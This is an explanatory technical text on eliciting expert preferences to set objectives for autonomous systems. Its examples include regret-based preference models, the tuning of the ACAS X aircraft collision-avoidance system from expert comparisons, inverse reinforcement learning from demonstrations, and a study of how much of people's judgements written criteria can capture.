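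With an error-prone expert, the entropy rule still did best, Bayesian inference with random questions came second, and UTASTAR did little better than guessing the weights. Lepird explains that when answers are consistent, each new one can shrink the region of possible weights, so even the corner that the linear program picks gets closer to the true weights. Contradictory answers enlarge the region, and the linear program still returns a corner although the true weights are somewhere inside.

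The test with the error-prone expert, however, shows more about how the methods cope with an expert who rarely commits to an answer than about how they cope with mistakes. By the printed formula, the probability of answering "no difference" is exp(−0.1 × the difference in scores). The simulated expert would therefore give that answer 82 per cent of the time for designs 2 points apart, a typical difference in this test, and 45 per cent of the time even for the largest possible difference, 8 points. When the expert did choose between designs 2 points apart, the choice was wrong only 12 per cent of the time.

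The comparison is otherwise fair to UTASTAR. Bayesian inference beat it even when its questions were chosen at random, so the advantage didn't come only from choosing better questions. The simulated expert's errors followed a different formula from the one the Bayesian method assumed. But Lepird tested only one set of true weights and three measures. The results are good evidence that a linear program is a poor choice when answers conflict, and weaker evidence about how many questions a human expert would need. Lepird later used the Bayesian method with aviation experts to tune aircraft collision warnings.

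### Whether people judge outcomes or decisions

Many studies show people short clips instead of whole runs. The usual response model assumes that people compare the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this overlooks where a clip begins and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it hits, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second car has touched anything, yet most people would surely prefer the second clip.

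They propose that people judge *regret*, which is how far the choices in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. If nothing depends on chance,

regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward obtainable from a situation onwards. Suppose a vehicle is ten steps from its goal and each step costs 1. After two steps towards the goal, its partial return is −2 and V(end) is −8, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. After two steps away, its partial return is also −2 but V(end) is −12, so its regret is 4. When chance is involved, regret measures the quality of the decision and ignores luck. Buying a lottery ticket is then a bad choice even if the ticket wins.

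Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 online workers, who had learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. They scored the models by average log loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the answers people gave. Guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 per cent for those answers. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

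The regret model also needed fewer answers to learn good behaviour. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. These results may overstate how well the partial return model performs, because the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help it.

Partial return has another problem that more answers do not solve. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it can change the best policy. For example, if each step added 1 point instead of subtracting 1, the van would score highest by never arriving.

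The main objection to regret is that it assumes people know what the best behaviour would have been. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two that requires less knowledge. Knox and colleagues accept that regret's assumption is less accurate for people with less expertise, so it should suit experienced practitioners better than the online workers in their test. An expert driver may still misjudge what is best for a machine that reacts faster but sees less well.

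Assuming the wrong preference model doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) explains that if people judge regret but the algorithm assumes they judge partial return, it learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one. A system that uses this as its reward can still find the best policy. But the learned values are not weights on outcomes that an expert could check, and there is little reason to expect them to suit a different road, because the best action depends on the surroundings. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this error in detail. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret outside robotics, to text.

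A question's wording can affect which standard people use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked some people which path they preferred, others which had better immediate outcomes, and others which reflected better decision-making. Asking about outcomes moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking about decisions had no significant effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret. Each group had only nine people. Teaching people to calculate either quantity had a stronger effect. However, the training in regret did not carry over to a new task, and the researchers suspect that it tired people out.

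An analyst can avoid most of the problem by showing whole runs. If two runs start in the same situation and continue to the end, and chance plays no part, regret and partial return predict the same answers. Luck is still a problem on the road, because a bad decision can turn out well, as when a driver overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody. If the expert rates that pass poorly, a model based only on gap and waiting time will attribute her disapproval to the wrong measure. The analyst can ask her to judge only what happened, or show her many runs of each policy so that she also sees the unlucky outcomes. Katz and colleagues showed many runs, starting both policies from the same set of situations.

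### Presenting the comparisons

Clips in research are often very short. *STAIR* (2025) used clips of one and two seconds, and *S-EPOA* (2024) used 1.5 seconds. In both, the researchers gave the answers themselves and already knew the tasks. *S-EPOA* also had written instructions, such as to put standing upright ahead of speed, which supply the standard that an elicitation is supposed to discover.

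Short clips can be hard to judge. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) instructed people to play a video game for five minutes before comparing clips of it, because a short clip often doesn't show what the game is about. Participants in *PREFAB* (2026), who labelled emotions rather than comparing behaviours, called reacting to very short clips without a preview "stressful" and "fatiguing". *PREFAB* set a minimum clip length of five seconds, partly because people take about one to three seconds to respond to what they see.

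A two-second clip of overtaking can't show a twenty-second wait. A pair of such clips might also compare a car that is still following the cyclist with one that is already alongside. *STAIR* tries to avoid this mismatch by comparing clips from the same stage of a task. For overtaking, each clip should run from the moment the car catches up with the cyclist until it is back in its lane. Longer clips take more time to watch, and a single answer doesn't show which part of the clip decided it, so the analyst should ask the expert.

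Analysts can take the pairs of behaviours from recordings or construct them. Shi and Knox construct them from numbers, as in "would you rather" questions. Constructing pairs lets the analyst choose exactly which trade-off to ask about, keep everything else equal and round the figures. Recorded passes may differ in ways that no measure captures, such as whether the cyclist wobbles, and the expert may respond to those differences. But constructed pairs work better as simulated drives than as lists of numbers, which may mean little to a driver.

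Constructed behaviour also has to be believable. Katz and colleagues point out that choosing behaviour purely for its information does nothing to make it realistic. They fixed a large reward for landing so that every flight they showed would land and the expert wouldn't waste answers on what everyone already knew. Lepird's method compares designs that the optimiser has already produced, so they are guaranteed to be feasible, but the available pairs may not include the most informative trade-off.

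Comparisons should also offer "no difference" and "can't tell" as separate answers, as Knox and colleagues did, so that experts don't have to choose at random. "No difference" indicates that the expert's weights are close to the plane where the two behaviours score equally. If the driver had given this answer when offered a 29.8-second wait, it would have located her angle almost exactly. "Can't tell" may mean only that the video was unclear, and Knox and colleagues excluded those answers.

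Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" answer to the logistic model through a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person notices. With δ = 1, the probability of that answer is 46 per cent when the scores are equal and 10 per cent when they differ by 3. In their simulations, offering this answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later paper, reports that choosing questions by information gain led to fewer "about equal" answers than choosing them by volume removal. An expert who often answers "about equal" may therefore be seeing badly chosen pairs. She may also be avoiding a trade-off she finds uncomfortable, such as a cyclist's injury against other people's time, and in that case the analyst should ask her about it directly.

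## Aircraft collision avoidance tuned by expert comparisons

ACAS X is a system for preventing mid-air collisions. Its developers used aviation experts' comparisons to decide how it should balance safety against false alarms. ACAS X computes its advice by minimising a set of penalties, whereas TCAS, the system it should eventually replace, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand.

### The rules in TCAS

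Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last safeguard in case air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. A *traffic alert* tells the pilots to look out for another aircraft. If the danger grows, a *resolution advisory* tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft in straight lines, then applies a large set of rules.

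The rules work well but are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years, although it made only a few changes. It is also impossible to foresee every encounter. In 2002 a controller and TCAS gave contradictory instructions over Überlingen, Germany, and the resulting collision killed 71 people. Engineers have since corrected that flaw, but Lepird points out that nobody can guarantee there isn't another.

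TCAS also gives many needless alerts. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reports that more than 80 per cent of its alerts occur when the aircraft are safely and intentionally separated. Pilots don't always obey it. According to US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) figures cited by The Air Current, 65 per cent of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70 per cent with advisories to descend. Some studies suggest that pilots respond more readily when there are fewer needless alerts.

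### Advice computed from penalties

The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. Its engineers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and set a penalty for each undesirable event. A computer then works out which advice has the lowest expected total penalty. Five variables describe the situation: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the current advisory, and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. If s is a situation and a is a possible piece of advice, the expected penalty is

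Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate penalty, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the minimum reflects the assumption that the system will give the best advice from then on. A computer solves this equation in advance and stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the penalties every second and chooses the advice with the lowest one. In one example that Rosenkrans reports, the system advised the pilot to level off because that carried a penalty of 0.1, compared with 0.8 for staying silent.

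Rosenkrans also gives example penalties of 1 for a near-collision and 0.01 for an alert. Ignoring other penalties, an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. Doubling the penalty on alerts would raise that threshold to two points, so pilots would hear fewer alerts but have more near-collisions.

A computer calculates the ACAS X tables by optimisation, using the engineers' model and penalties. It does not learn from examples or by trial and error, and a pilot carries out the advice, so ACAS X is not a learning-enabled autonomous system in the strict sense. The Air Current attributes the tables to machine learning, but the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) describes them more accurately as "optimized resolution logic". The elicitation problem is the same for an optimiser as for a learning system, because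 both find whatever behaviour scores best, whether or not anybody wanted it.

### Nine rounds of tuning

The first ACAS X tables produced a lot of unwanted behaviour, and Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months correcting it. They measured safety mainly by near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They also measured *operational suitability*, meaning how little the alerts disrupt normal traffic, and *pilot acceptability*, which includes how rarely the system reverses its advice. In each of nine rounds they computed a table, ran it on millions of modelled encounters and more than 100,000 recorded ones, listed its faults and adjusted the penalties.

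In the first round, ACAS X reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds. The team raised the penalty on a first reversal and made the penalty on any further reversal infinite. In the first three rounds, ACAS X also issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more that told pilots to climb or descend, so the team raised the general penalty on alerts and added one that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. This encouraged the system to choose the mildest advice that would work.

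The team also examined hundreds of encounters one by one. Pilots find reversals confusing, but some are necessary. The team decided that a reversal was acceptable only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first advisory and made that advisory unsafe. Otherwise, the first advisory should have been different. Once the team could describe a fault in general terms, a computer could search all the recordings for it.

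By the last round, the risk of a near-collision was 59 per cent lower with ACAS X than with TCAS. ACAS X also produced 28 per cent fewer disruptive alerts and about two thirds fewer reversals. Holland and colleagues report the fall in total alerts as both 50 and 59 per cent. They had required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure, but it strengthened its advice during an encounter 6 per cent more often because it started with milder advice. The recordings came from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so they may leave out encounters in which only ACAS X would have alerted, which would make its alert rate look lower than it is.

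### Penalties inside, outcomes outside

As a statement of values, an infinite penalty on a second reversal would be absurd, because it means that the system should accept a certain collision rather than reverse its advice twice. It makes sense only as a setting that improves the results in simulation. Lepird's work separates such settings from the outcomes people care about:

penalties → table of advice → simulated traffic → outcome measures → utility

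The penalties form a reward function, which the computer uses to calculate the table. The utility function scores the finished table on its outcomes in simulated traffic, such as the rate of near-collisions, and engineers tune the penalties to maximize that score. Experts judged only the outcomes and never had to choose the penalty for a reversal.

They could hardly have set the penalties well, because doubling the penalty on alerts need not halve the number of alerts and may change several other outcomes. Engineers could learn the effects of a set of penalties only by simulation, which took 20 to 25 minutes per set, even on 512 computers. Lepird therefore fitted a statistical surface, called a *surrogate model*, to the results so far. It predicts the score of an untested set of penalties and how uncertain that prediction is. The computer tests the set with the greatest expected improvement,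 then refits the surface. This step does use machine learning, but only on the ground, to search for penalties.

The surrogate model predicts a single score, so Lepird had to combine the outcome measures into one utility function, and that required weights.

### The small test

Lepird first tried the method with two penalties and two outcome measures, near-collisions and needless alerts. The search began with weights of 0.990 on near-collisions and 0.010 on alerts, which Lepird describes as naive. After 50 designs, an expert compared some of them, and the inference algorithm changed the weights to 0.508 and 0.492. Lepird then continued the search from that point twice, for 50 designs with the old weights and 50 with the new ones.

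The new weights do not mean that the expert considered an alert as bad as a near-collision. Lepird converts each measure m into a value by comparing it with a target t:

value = exp(−(m/t)²)

(The thesis omits the minus sign, but without it more collisions would improve the score.) The value is 1 when the rate is zero, 0.37 when it equals the target and 0.02 when it is twice the target. The weight therefore applies to performance relative to the target, not to a single event. Near the targets, one more event matters in proportion to the weight divided by the target, and near-collisions are far rarer than alerts.

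Lepird does not give the targets, but the plotted designs have roughly 4 to 8 near-collisions per 100,000 and alert rates of 0.3 to 0.5. Suppose the targets were 6 per 100,000 and 0.4, and both rates referred to the same encounters. One more near-collision would count as much as about 6,900 more alerts under the new weights, compared with 660,000 under the old ones. The old weights look like an answer to "Which matters more?", a question that ignores the ranges of the measures.

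An expert may also want fewer alerts for the sake of safety, because pilots may lose trust in the system after a string of false alarms. Holland and colleagues simulated pilots who respond in a standard way and never lose trust. If real pilots do, some of the weight that experts put on alerts reflects collisions that such a simulation cannot show. An analyst should ask experts whether they are allowing for lost trust, because its effect is a factual question that data on pilots' responses could help to answer.

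The old weights put too much emphasis on safety relative to alerts, and switching to the new weights led the search to designs much closer to what the expert wanted. Both searches started from the same 50 designs, so the comparison is fair, and it shows that a few answers can change which designs an optimiser finds. But it involved only one expert and two measures, and Lepird did not have anyone else judge the resulting designs.

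### The full application

The full optimisation took several months. Lepird tuned the eight most important penalties against twelve measures of safety and operational suitability, starting with weights set by intuition. After several weeks, Lepird showed five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential vendors and pilot associations. They said which designs they preferred, given their stake in the project, and added comments. The algorithm used only the preferences.

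Lepird left out the names of the measures to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial". In the formula for value, a lower number is better on every measure. The last column below compares the average design before and after the elicitation.

| Measure | Weight before | Weight after | Change in average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.054 | Almost none |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.093 | Almost none |
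| 3 | 0.123 | 0.147 | 6% better |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 8% better |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.077 | 15% worse |
| 6 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 3% worse |
| 7 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 33% worse |
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 31% better |
| 9 | 0.170 | 0.037 | 9% worse |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 3% better |
| 11 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 90% better |
| 12 | 0.050 | 0.232 | 3% better |

The groups had said that measures 1 and 2 were better than expected, that 3 and 4 should improve, at the expense of 1 and 2 if necessary, and that 12 needed improvement. The new weights follow these comments, which is good evidence that the algorithm inferred the experts' preferences roughly correctly. Measures 3, 4 and 12 then improved, with almost no loss on 1 and 2. The programme's sponsors were satisfied with the balance of the best designs.

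The results for the other measures are harder to explain. Measure 6 got slightly worse although its weight rose nearly sevenfold, and measure 11 improved by 90 per cent although its weight halved. A design can improve on one measure as a side effect of changes aimed at another, but the 90 per cent figure is so extreme that it may be a misprint.

Lepird admits that the comparison lacks a control. The second search started where the first had stopped, so the results would probably have improved even with the old weights. A proper test would also have continued the search with the old weights, as the small test did, but Lepird did not have the computers or staff for it. The table therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the experts' answers.

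Comparing five designs also gives little information about twelve weights. Five designs form ten pairs, but the differences within those pairs are all combinations of just four differences. However many experts reply, their answers can therefore give information about only four combinations of the weights, and the rest depends on the intuitive weights Lepird started with. Lepird later optimised and asked again several times, which would have added information if the new designs differed in new ways. An analyst who can show only a few designs should choose ones that differ on the measures whose weights are most in doubt.

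### Choosing from a curve

Experts chose the settings for traffic alerts without assigning weights to the performance measures. The two main measures were the number of traffic alerts and the number of surprise advisories, which are resolution advisories not preceded by a traffic alert at least six seconds earlier. Lepird computed the *Pareto front*, the set of designs for which neither number can be reduced without increasing the other.

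The first front revealed a fault in the design. If ACAS X had given as many traffic alerts as TCAS, it would have given about three times as many surprise advisories. Changing the weights could not have fixed this, because weights only select among the available designs. Lepird traced the problem to a rule that let ACAS X give a traffic alert only when two conditions were met. When another aircraft was at almost the same altitude, the system delayed the alert until it was clear whether climbing or descending was better, although a warning would have been useful either way. Lepird changed the rule to require only one of the conditions.

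FAA experts then picked a design from the new front. In simulation, it issued 1,056 traffic alerts, compared with 1,224 for TCAS, and both issued 13 surprise advisories. Alerts that stopped and then started again fell from 31 to 11.

This method suits problems with two measures that experts understand and designs that are quick to test. The simulated pilots ignored traffic alerts, so Lepird could replay stored encounters and test a design in under two seconds. Covering the Pareto front for twelve measures would take far too many designs, especially if each took 20 minutes to test.

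### Whether the simulated traffic is realistic

All these results depend on simulated traffic, and a system tuned on unrealistic encounters may do badly in the air. For ordinary aircraft, engineers can build the simulation from radar data, and one model built this way used almost 400,000 encounters. In 2019 no such data existed for air taxis, so Katz and colleagues used expert comparisons.

In Katz and colleagues' method, an expert judges which landings look more realistic rather than which are better. Realism is a question of fact, so the answers could eventually be checked against records of real air taxis. The comparisons determined the penalties for acceleration, jerk and speed near the ground. Some simulated aircraft slowed so much on approach that they began flying backwards, so the researchers also had to add a fixed penalty for doing so.

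When the simulated expert answered wrongly 10 per cent of the time, the estimates barely changed. At 20 per cent they took noticeably more questions to settle, and at 30 per cent they no longer approached the true weights. These tests show that the method can recover a consistent idea of realism despite some mistakes, but not that experts have an accurate idea of how an aircraft they have never seen in service will fly.

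### Standards and service

The FAA's standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in March 2022. By September 2023, according to Maggard, nobody had applied to certify an ACAS Xa product. The Air Current reported in 2026 that the FAA had not yet certified a commercial version. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that European regulators have approved ACAS Xa but no airline there uses it yet. A manager at the manufacturer ACSS expects it to enter service between 2035 and 2040, because current rules require it only on entirely new aircraft types. ACSS plans to certify a version for uncrewed aircraft in 2027.

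The evidence for the tuned system still comes from simulations and test flights, not from airline service. The Air Current reports a 20 per cent reduction in collision risk and a 65 per cent reduction in needless alerts compared with TCAS. That reduction in risk is much smaller than the 59 per cent Holland and colleagues found in 2013. Giving alerts more weight could explain the difference, but we can't tell from these figures because they come from different comparisons.

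In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB has since recommended ACAS X for new and existing airliners. But the aircraft collided at about 300 feet, and TCAS gives no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet. ACAS Xa has the same limit, partly to keep it familiar to crews trained on TCAS. The limit overrides the table, so no change to the weights or penalties would produce an advisory at that height. Analysts should therefore ask experts about a system's fixed rules as well as the outcomes the optimiser can change.

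## Learning standards that experts can show but not state

Interviews, weights and comparisons all depend on a list of measures, but that list leaves out some of what guides an expert. A driver may hang back from certain cyclists on every run without being able to say what she noticed about them. The analyst can instead try to infer the objective from what experts do, or train a model on their judgements without naming any criteria.

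### Inferring the objective from demonstrations

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the system to take the action the expert took in each recorded situation. It needs no objective, but small errors accumulate. A car that drifts slightly wide reaches positions the expert was never in, where it has nothing to copy. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a partial remedy in which the expert reviews the situations the system got into and supplies the right action for each.

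*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains the system on that reward. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, and fail at junctions the expert never visited. An inferred reward might instead favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which the robot can look for anywhere.

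The classic method assumes a weighted sum. The score of a policy π is then

J(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + … + wₙμₙ(π)

where μ₁(π) is the average total of the first measure over the policy's runs, and so on. Robotics texts call the measures *features*. If the expert's policy is the best possible, it must score at least as high as every other policy. Each alternative therefore rules out some weights, just as an answer to a comparison query does, and the expert never has to answer anything.

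In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng turned this idea into a procedure and used it to learn different driving styles on a simulated highway, according to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025).

1. Compute the average total of each measure over the expert's runs, and do the same for some starting policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
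3. Compute the best policy under those weights and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is negligible.

The procedure produces a policy whose totals nearly match the expert's. If the totals differ by at most ε, the scores also differ by at most ε, for any weights of length 1 or less. The system therefore does about as well as the expert even if the procedure has found the wrong weights. This is enough to copy the expert on the same roads, but an analyst who wants to inspect the weights or use them on different roads needs the right ones.

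### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Demonstrations alone can't identify the weights. If every weight is zero, all policies score the same, so the expert's policy is tied for best. Even among sensible weights, many different sets can produce the same best policy.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by predicting how often the expert would choose each trajectory. Many such predictions match the expert's averages on every measure. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond those averages. When actions have certain results, it takes the form

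P(τ) = exp(G(τ)) / Z

where G(τ) is the weighted sum for the trajectory and Z adds up exp(G) over all possible trajectories. A run that scores one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. With only two possible trajectories, this is the logistic response model for comparisons.

To find the weights, the computer compares the expert's averages with the ones the formula predicts. It raises the weight on any measure where the expert's average is higher, lowers it where the expert's is lower, and repeats until the averages match. *HAD-Gen* (2025) applies this rule to recorded traffic, using measures of risk such as the time gap to the vehicle ahead.

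Suppose a driver meets cyclists on two roads. She can pass at once with a gap of 120 centimetres or wait for a gap of 150, which takes 15 seconds on the first road and 36 on the second. In 30 passes on each road, she waits 24 times on the first and 11 times on the second. On the value curves used earlier, the wider gap adds 0.25, while waiting subtracts 0.25 on the first road and 0.6 on the second.

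With both weights at zero, the formula predicts that she waits half the time on each road. Her average gap value is 0.646, above the predicted 0.625, and her average waiting value is 0.790, above the predicted 0.788. The computer therefore raises both weights, but raises the gap weight more. They settle at about 11.1 for the gap and 5.5 for waiting. At that ratio she would wait up to 30 seconds for the wider gap. This agrees with her answers to the swing-weighting questions, although the computer inferred these weights only from her driving.

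The second road is essential because, on the first road alone, any weights fit as long as the one on the gap is 5.5 higher. With weights of 6 and 0.5, a driver would wait three minutes for the wider gap, but with weights of 100 and 94.5, the driver would wait only 16 seconds. Analysts should therefore record experts in situations where the trade-offs differ, which may require a simulator.

### When the measures have no names

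With the method so far, the expert doesn't have to state weights, but the computer still needs a list of measures. If the driver also waits whenever a cyclist looks over their shoulder, and no measure captures that, the computer will attribute those waits to the gap.

Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network removes the need for a list. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated robot that meets a person in a narrow opening. The network takes an overhead image and the recent movements of the robot and the person, and outputs a reward for each square of a six-metre floor map. The robot learned from 15 demonstrations to wait and let the person through, without being given a rule to yield.

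Fifteen demonstrations left many squares unvisited, so the researchers generated extra trajectories and penalised the network for giving neighbouring squares very different rewards. Both additions came from the researchers, not the demonstrators. With so few demonstrations, such assumptions can determine much of the objective, and nobody can tell which parts of it they determined.

### Skilled but imperfect experts

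Abbeel and Ng's procedure assumes the expert's behaviour is optimal. If it isn't, there may be no weights under which it scores higher than every alternative, and the procedure can return weights of zero. A later method, *maximum margin planning*, adds slack variables like those in UTASTAR, which allow the expert's behaviour to score lower than some alternatives, with a penalty. The maximum-entropy form also allows for mistakes, because it predicts that the expert will sometimes choose a worse trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues developed it for driving data that were "inherently noisy and imperfect".

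These corrections work for occasional slips but not for habits. If a driver always overestimates the gap she leaves, her recordings will include many close passes, and the computer will infer that she cares little about the gap. The same happens if she passes close because she can't see far enough ahead to choose a better moment. In both cases the method mistakes a limit on her skill or her view for a preference. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), imperfect experts are still a central concern in the field.

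Gammelli and colleagues describe keeping only the highest-scoring demonstrations, but scoring them requires the objective that the analyst is trying to find. The expert can sort them instead. Most people can recognise a better run than they can reliably drive, so it makes sense to play a driver's runs back to her and discard the ones she says don't meet her standard.

### A robot arm trained from demonstrations

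Inverse reinforcement learning has usually needed thousands of attempts, which is impractical on real hardware. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, trained real robot arms in under 40 minutes per task. They gave the arms recordings of a human operator doing the task, but not the operator's commands or a reward. One network learned to score the demonstrations above the robot's own attempts. Another learned to predict the results of actions, so the arm could plan actions that would score highly.

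| Task | Inferred reward, best point in training | Inferred reward, end of training | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Picking up and placing an object | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |

The figures are success rates averaged over three training runs. One reinforcement learning method never succeeded; it used demonstrations that included the operator's commands and, where one was known, a hand-designed reward. The researchers used success labels to pick the best point in training afterwards, so the end-of-training column better reflects what a user without such labels would get. In that column, the inferred reward is far ahead on one task, level on another and behind on the simplest.

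The study shows that a machine can infer a usable reward from demonstrations on physical hardware. But anyone can state what counts as success in placing an object, so the study doesn't show that the method can recover a subtle standard of quality, such as how a considerate driver passes a cyclist.

### Training on judgements instead of criteria

An analyst can also collect many behaviours and experts' judgements of them, then train a neural network to predict the judgement from the whole record of a behaviour. The network's output then serves as the utility function. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this improves on a list of written criteria. They used 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

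They did not ask anyone to rate anything. They used decisions people had already made, which they divided into 42 prediction tasks of three types. Gatekeepers accept or reject a text, as when a conference accepts a paper. Experts select a few winners from a pool, as when a jury awards a prize. Communities vote, as when readers upvote a story or researchers cite a paper. For most tasks, they compared three models:

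- *Programs* compute properties of the text, such as whether code passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs.
- *Programs plus written criteria* add standards stated in words, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" for a proof. A language model scores each text as meeting the criterion, partly meeting it or failing it.
- *The full model* is a language model trained on the texts and judgements themselves, with or without the criterion scores.

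The models are nested, since a program is a special case of a written criterion and the full model can draw on both. Spangher and colleagues score each model by the probability that it ranks a preferred text above one that people passed over, so guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes on stories, written criteria score 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore achieve 57 per cent of the full model's advantage over guessing (0.165 of 0.292), and the remaining 43 per cent is the *articulability gap*.

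Spangher and colleagues analysed 19 tasks by field. The table gives the average gap in each field and the scores for one example task, whose own gap may differ from the average.

| Field | Average gap | Example | Programs | With written criteria | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 39% | Citations to a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 |
| Fiction | 39% | Upvotes on a story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 |
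| Humour | 15% | Upvotes on a joke | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| Code | 14% | Project accepts a change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 |
| Comments on regulations | 14% | Agency responds | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 |
| Mathematics | 12% | Votes on an answer | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| Press releases | 11% | News outlet picks up the story | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.774 |

In most fields, written criteria capture over 85 per cent of what the full model can predict. The researchers were surprised that humour was not among the hardest fields to put into words. The gap between programs and written criteria is less informative, because only 17 of the 940 program outputs check a definite property, such as whether tests pass, and all 17 are for code. Nearly all the others are surface statistics such as length, so a carefully built checker might do better.

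### Estimating the criteria nobody found

A gap could simply mean that the researchers missed some criteria. They used four automated methods to propose criteria, then estimated the value of the ones still missing with *capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to count animals. If most of the fish in a net already carry tags from an earlier catch, few fish remain uncounted. Similarly, if most newly proposed criteria repeat earlier ones, few remain undiscovered. The estimate is

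value still missing ≤ G × m / (1 − m)

where G is the improvement from the last round of proposals and m is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round raised the score by 0.006 and 40 per cent of its proposals were new, the missing criteria would add at most 0.004.

The formula assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. Spangher and colleagues tested it by stopping seven searches early, at a total of 30 different points, and the later gains always stayed within the bound. For story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, against a projected limit of 0.668. Better wording, stronger judges and other ways of combining the criteria didn't close the gap either.

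The full model's score could also be too high, because the model can use incidental features such as when a story was posted. Correcting for these features lowers its projected score on story upvotes to 0.73. The researchers estimate the gap on this task at 34 to 43 per cent, but the two projected limits would give a gap of about 27 per cent. The gap in peer review is less certain, because the bound on missing criteria is still large for citations and the search for criteria on paper acceptance was only exploratory.

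A more basic limitation is that no domain expert wrote criteria for the study. The search drew on published guidance and proposals from language models, so it could have missed the kind of rare but decisive criterion that the critical decision method might draw out of a practitioner.

### What stressing stated criteria loses

Spangher and colleagues also looked at groups of texts from which people had chosen a winner, such as several answers to one question. The full model chose better than the criteria in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two picked different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. For stories, the ratio was 1.5.

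They then generated 18 candidate texts for each prompt, added texts written by people, and ranked each pool with both models. On average, the full model's top-ranked text was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked text was at only the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. Selecting by stated criteria therefore loses more on unstated preferences than selecting by the full model loses on the stated criteria. For one story prompt, the criteria model favoured a scene with rising tension and plenty of dialogue, while the full model favoured a first-person account with a distinctive voice.

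This evidence is weaker than the choices among human texts, because nobody asked people which generated texts they preferred. It also comes from ranking finished texts, not from training a model, which the researchers leave to future work. Training could make the loss larger, since an optimiser can keep optimising for the stated criteria long after they stop tracking quality.

### What carries over to vehicles and robots

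The study covers only texts, but a driver's standards also depend on motion, sound and feel. Its judgements are imperfect measures of quality, since citations measure attention and whether a project accepts a change depends on what its maintainers need at the time. An analyst can instead ask an expert the intended question directly.

The results suggest that the gap may be smaller for a panel of experts than for the public. It tends to grow with the number of people judging, and it was smallest for expert selections. In fiction, written criteria predicted experts' best-of lists as well as the full model did. A small group of driving examiners is more like the editors of such a list than like a crowd of voters. But expert selections were also the hardest to predict by any method, so all three models may have missed part of the experts' standard.

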